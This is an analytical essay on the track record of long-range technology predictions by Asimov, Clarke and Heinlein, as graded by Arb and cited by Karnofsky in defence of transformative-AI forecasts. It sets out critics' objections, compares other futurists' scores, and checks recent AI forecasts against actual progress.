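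In 1960 Clarke wrongly predicted that huge factories, powered by cheap nuclear fusion, would extract fresh water, magnesium, copper and many other materials from the sea, "perhaps before the end of this century". No such factory existed even by 2010. The illustrated book of 1986 contains other wrong predictions that are probably not Clarke's own, such as ordinary passengers flying at Mach 2 in 2019. Arb also marked the book's forecast of large-scale aquaculture wrong, even though fish farms now supply about half of the world's seafood.

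Karnofsky found Clarke's predictions less satisfying than Asimov's, because many are about the details of rocketry and are hard to interpret. The hit rate also leaves out some of Clarke's more interesting ideas, because Arb lists a number of claims from *Profiles of the Future* without grading them. In one, Clarke describes a business lunch with the two halves of the table 10,000 miles apart, joined by wide-screen color television. In another, a company has no central office, only the equivalent of a telephone number. Both would look good today. But the same list includes trips to Mars in a few hours and a space-warp that lets people step from one continent to another, so grading all of it might not have raised his hit rate.

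### Heinlein's hits and misses

In Karnofsky's view, Heinlein often made outlandish predictions about space travel and easily improved his score by ruling out things that are probably impossible, such as time travel.

Karnofsky was impressed that Heinlein expected us to still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until he found another source in which Heinlein wrote that "Cancer, the common cold, and tooth decay will all be conquered." Because these predictions contradict each other, one had to be right and the other wrong. If Arb graded both, the pair raised Heinlein's overall hit rate, which was below 50%.

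He did make some reasonable predictions. He expected scientists to know a great deal about how the brain functions by 2000, but not to explain how matter becomes aware of itself. He also predicted that wars would continue and that humanity would survive. Karnofsky guesses that many people disagreed at the time. If humanity had died out, though, no one would have been left to grade the survival prediction as wrong.

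Opinions differ a lot on Heinlein's best-known list of predictions, which he wrote in 1949 about the year 2000. Open Culture's *Sci-Fi Writer Robert Heinlein Imagines the Year 2000 in 1949* (2013) judges it mostly wrong. John C. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, calls the predictions "both bold and accurate" on the whole and considers the misses reasonable guesses. Arb's grades support "bold" much better than "accurate". By those grades, Heinlein took far more risks than Clarke, but almost none of his risky predictions came true.

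### Did accuracy fall with distance?

The data provide very little evidence on whether longer-range predictions were less reliable. Karnofsky left out the few predictions with horizons under 30 years, so there is no short-range group for comparison. Many of the remaining predictions have only imputed dates, and Karnofsky's tables don't divide the results by horizon.

Clarke's dated predictions mostly fall into two groups. Those from the 1986 book are generally for 2019, 33 years ahead, and at least two dozen others were made in 1950 for 2000, 50 years ahead. Comparing the groups wouldn't show how distance alone affects accuracy, because they also differ in subject and author. The 1986 book covers subjects from cars to hospitals, while Clarke's work from 1950 includes technical writing about rockets, which he knew well.

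Even the definite dates are sometimes doubtful. In three of Karnofsky's four examples of Clarke's predictions, the listed date doesn't match the quoted words. He lists the 1964 satellite prediction under 2000, but Clarke wrote "perhaps only fifty years from now", which would be 2014. He lists the fusion-powered factories under 2010, though Clarke's wording implies 2000. Correcting these two dates wouldn't change either grade.

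The remaining date matters more because correcting it would remove a prediction from the 30-year data. Clarke wrote that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars "before this story is twice its present age." Karnofsky treats this as a prediction made in 1949 about 1983. But a story from 1949 reaches twice its present age in 1983 only if it was 17 years old when Clarke wrote the sentence. He must therefore have written it around 1966, which makes the horizon 17 years instead of 34. The prediction appears to be one of the five misses in Clarke's strictest set, and without it his hit rate there would rise from 55% to 60%.

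## What the results say about long-range forecasting

Karnofsky used Arb's grades to defend long-range forecasts about AI. His argument has four premises:

1. Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke did not become famous by predicting the future correctly.
2. Their predictions were somewhat like today's forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.
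3. About half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions came true, although many weren't obvious, so the record is "fine".
4. People who forecast AI today work much more carefully than the three writers did, so their forecasts should be at least as good.

Holden Karnofsky concludes that the record of past futurists is no reason to dismiss the idea that advanced AI could make this the most important century. Critics disputed all four of his premises.

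### Did foresight make the writers famous?

The commenter Chris Lons pointed out that a book usually becomes a classic decades after it comes out, and by then a novel whose future has turned out ridiculous may have lost its readers. He gave the example of C. S. Lewis's space trilogy, in which life on other planets now looks absurd. Another commenter objected that Asimov was hardly a random clever person who made some predictions, since he wrote an enormous amount about science and often discussed the future on television. Similarly, Clarke described a system of communications satellites in 1945.

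But the filter for accurate predictors can't have been very strict, because Heinlein passed it with a hit rate of 32%. The novels also contain plenty of bad guesses. A third commenter listed Clarke's hypersonic airliners of the 1970s and Heinlein's base on Pluto in the year 2000. In *Childhood's End*, a Clarke character in the 21st century has to search a specialized library to identify a star's catalogue number. Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke became the Big Three despite these misses. The filter also never applied to the people who wrote most of the 1986 book.

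Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke probably knew more about science than most thoughtful people. That makes them a poor sample of thoughtful people, but a better match for AI forecasters, many of whom work in AI.

### Are the predictions like forecasts about AI?

One commenter thought Karnofsky's claims about AI were far wilder than anything in his examples, such as a telephone with a screen. Karnofsky argues that this century AI may do scientific research much better and faster than people, causing an explosion in productivity, and that digital people may exist.

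The writers made some predictions on that scale too, but the ones described above mostly failed, including sentient computers by 1990, hormones against death, fusion-powered factories that mine the sea, and routine travel between planets. The three writers got 25 of the predictions Arb rated as difficult right and 37 wrong, a hit rate of 40%. But difficulty measures how surprising a prediction was, not how much it would change the world. Asimov's forecast that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014 counts as difficult, even though it is mostly a prediction that people would not have landed there yet. The hit rate for world-changing predictions is probably well below half.

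Luu objects to the comparison for a different reason, which is that most of the writers' predictions are vague. A vague prediction can come true in many ways, so their hit rate is weak evidence about how accurate precise forecasts are. Karnofsky relies partly on precise forecasts, including those in *Bio Anchors*, a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need. He summarizes the report as giving a more than 10% chance that transformative AI will be developed by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

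Luu is right about those dates, because a record of undated predictions can't show that anyone can predict whether a technology will arrive in 2036 or 2055. The objection is weaker against the broader claim that transformative AI may arrive sometime this century, which is about as vague as many of Clarke's predictions.

### What does a hit rate of one half mean?

Karnofsky admits he has no clear benchmark for calling the record "fine". He looked at how hard the predictions seemed and invited readers to do the same.

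We can't tell from the hit rates how useful the predictions were without knowing how likely each event looked at the time. Suppose a well-informed person in 1964 would have given each of Asimov's predictions a probability *p*, and half of them then came true. If that person had known how reliable Asimov would be, hearing him predict an event should have multiplied its odds by (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. If *p* was 10%, the odds rise ninefold, and Asimov was a very useful forecaster. If it was 50%, they don't change, and if it was 70%, his prediction was a reason to think the event less likely.

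Heinlein's difficult predictions came true about 6% of the time, so they were useful only if a well-informed reader would otherwise have thought those events even less likely.

Nobody recorded *p*, and a coin flip is not a good substitute for it. When Asimov wrote about household appliances, he was not choosing from a list of possible answers. In his 2019 survey for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser contrasts such open-ended predictions with the questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to political experts. Tetlock's questions had a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so he knew a random guess would be right a third of the time.

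Muehlhauser suggests two other baselines, a poll of educated people from the time of the forecast or a simple extension of the existing trend. Arb graded neither of these, nor did it grade sceptics from that time, though one of Karnofsky's commenters wanted to know how often they had been right and why. Arb's difficulty ratings are the nearest thing to a baseline, but the scorers made them decades after the predictions.

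Karnofsky's conclusion may hold even without a baseline, because he claims so little. He thinks people should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously even if they can't tell whether forecasts about it are as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's. That's reasonable when the stakes are this high, since even a modest chance of another industrial revolution would be worth preparing for. But the argument then depends mostly on the stakes. The record only has to show that long-range predictions aren't almost always wrong, which it does. It doesn't give a probability for transformative AI, because Asimov's hit rate on telephones and Mars landings is not the chance that a particular claim about AI is true.

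### How did other futurists do?

Other forecasters' records offer a rough comparison, though every grader used different rules.

The closest parallel is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that lists 100 technical innovations. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that eight experts later judged about 45% of the list accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, so Muehlhauser considers them hugely overconfident. Karnofsky is more forgiving, arguing that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right and look foolish only when they claim to be nearly certain.

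*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, checked 435 forecasts from 16 reports by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations. Of the 260 that looked more than 20 years ahead, 36% were right. Mullins counted a forecast as right if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1970 about 2000 would be right if the event came between 1991 and 2009. Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts beat uninformed guesses, but Muehlhauser didn't find the study's model of guessing convincing and advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

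Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to rate predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) covers the predictions for 2009, which received about as many "true" and "weakly true" ratings as "false" and "weakly false" ones. In a 2020 follow-up on the predictions for 2019, the false ratings outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

Luu objects that Armstrong added up all the votes in the follow-up even though the volunteers had skipped questions as they pleased, so the totals don't show what share of the predictions came true. When Luu averaged the votes on each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 (about 3%) rounded to "true", whereas 12% of all votes were for "true". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts Luu's description of the problem but notes that a few dissenting raters can pull a prediction's average away from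 "true". For example, "true" was the most common vote on Kurzweil's prediction about cochlear implants, yet the votes averaged about 2.5 on a scale where 1 is true and 5 is false. If each prediction is graded by its most common vote, 14 of the 105 (13%) were true, which is almost the same as the 12% that Luu rejected.

Luu also graded futurists from a list on Wikipedia. Most had made too few checkable predictions for a percentage score. Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil has claimed 86% for himself, so a score can depend more on the grader than on the forecaster.

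| Forecasts | Years ahead | Counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein | 30 or more | Unambiguously right; grade 1 left out | 44%, 47%, 32% |
| Kahn and Wiener | 33 | Panel's average rating "okay" or better | about 45% |
| Mullins's long-range group | more than 20 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 36% |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | 10 | Votes for "true" or "weakly true" | about half |
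| Kurzweil for 2019 | 20 | Votes for "true" or "weakly true" | about a quarter |
| Dixon, Kurzweil, Kaku (Luu) | varied | Right on a strict reading | 10%, 7%, 3% |

Arb reports that all three writers beat Kurzweil. That is probably true for his 2019 predictions. Asimov and Clarke are well ahead of him, but Heinlein's lead is small and rests on 60 predictions, so it could be luck. Heinlein's lead grows if every near miss and every "weakly true" counts as wrong, because he still gets 28% while Kurzweil gets somewhere between 3% and 13%. But Arb's claim isn't true for the 2009 predictions, where Kurzweil's rate is about the same as Asimov's and Clarke's and better than Heinlein's. In Arb's defense, Kurzweil was predicting only ten years ahead.

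Luu concedes that the three writers still score significantly higher than the futurists on the Wikipedia list, even when near misses count as misses. A stricter grader would have to turn about two-thirds of Heinlein's hits and about three-quarters of Clarke's into misses to bring them down to Dixon's 10%.

Luu's theory might explain the gap. In Luu's comparison, the people who predicted well knew their subject deeply, while the futurists mostly knew the buzzwords. Asimov was a biochemist, Clarke had a degree in physics and mathematics, and Heinlein had worked as an engineer. But Kaku is a physicist and scored 3%.

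### Does more careful work help?

Karnofsky's impression is that the three writers mostly made offhand guesses. He notes that AI forecasters can draw on surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and on reports that Open Philanthropy's staff spent thousands of hours on. They also state probabilities, and many have trained themselves to judge how sure they should be.

The older studies offer little evidence that effort alone raises accuracy. Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and did about as well as Clarke. In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended numerical trends were right 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert judgment. But the expert forecasts all came from a 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the gap may reflect one bad report.

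The newer techniques have a better record, but over much shorter periods. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in Tetlock's later forecasting tournament looked one to six months ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research, the experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by about five years out, though it fell less than Muehlhauser had expected. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but researchers still have to find out how quickly that success fades on other kinds of question.

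Luu argues that stating a probability helps only if it comes from a deep understanding of the subject. Luu's example is *Bio Anchors*, whose results depend partly on how much cheaper computing will become. Luu says its author, who is not a hardware specialist, chose that figure without any basis.

In the comments on the LessWrong reply, a reader who disclosed being married to the report's author defended the report. Physics limits how cheap computing can get, and ordinary progress sets a minimum improvement. Within that range, raising the assumed improvement by a factor of ten million raises the probability of transformative AI by 2100 from 34% to 78%, but affects the probability for the next 10 or 20 years much less. Luu had misread how sensitive the model was, and corrected the article after another reader relayed the comment. The corrected numbers weaken Luu's example, since most of the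 uncertainty in the report is about how much computation it takes to train the AI, but that quantity is also very hard to estimate, so Luu's general point stands.

John Wentworth, commenting on Karnofsky's article, guessed that this care makes the forecasts slightly worse than the Big Three's, because their authors want to look respectable as well as be right. He pointed to an Open Philanthropy write-up on the risks of nanotechnology, which opens with a US government definition that, in his view, it doesn't really use in its reasoning. It also relies on reports from the National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society. Leech replied that this bias seems fairly small at Open Philanthropy, whose stranger work is comparable to Asimov's, and that the three writers had a huge bias towards being entertaining.

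Wentworth's examples show a cautious style, but they don't show that it made forecasts less accurate. He suggested looking at forecasts by consultancies and think tanks, and Mullins's sample comes close to that. The institutions in that sample got 36% right at more than 20 years, and the three writers together got 37% if every grade 1 counts as wrong. The rules differ too much for an exact comparison, but neither respectability nor effort had an obvious effect on accuracy.

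A commenter on Linch's *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022) would give past records almost no weight when judging a careful analysis like *Bio Anchors*. The commenter's reasoning is that even if past predictions were terrible, a reader who knows the subject could still tell whether a new one is reasonable. This argument is a good answer to people who reject AI forecasts without reading them, but it also means Asimov's successes do very little to support those forecasts.

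### Recent forecasts about AI

Some of the newer forecasts can already be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

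Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but AI had solved 94% by September. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes extremely fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its numerical measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

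These results count against the idea that AI forecasts are mostly hype. They give less support to Karnofsky's claim that careful methods make forecasts accurate, since superforecasters are the people best known for those methods. The misses are also correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, and his own forecasts often fell between the two possibilities. The acceleration did last, so one mistaken assumption made many forecasts too low.

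Eighteen months is also a very short test of an argument about forecasting decades ahead. One of the forecasts Todd discusses did cover decades. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.
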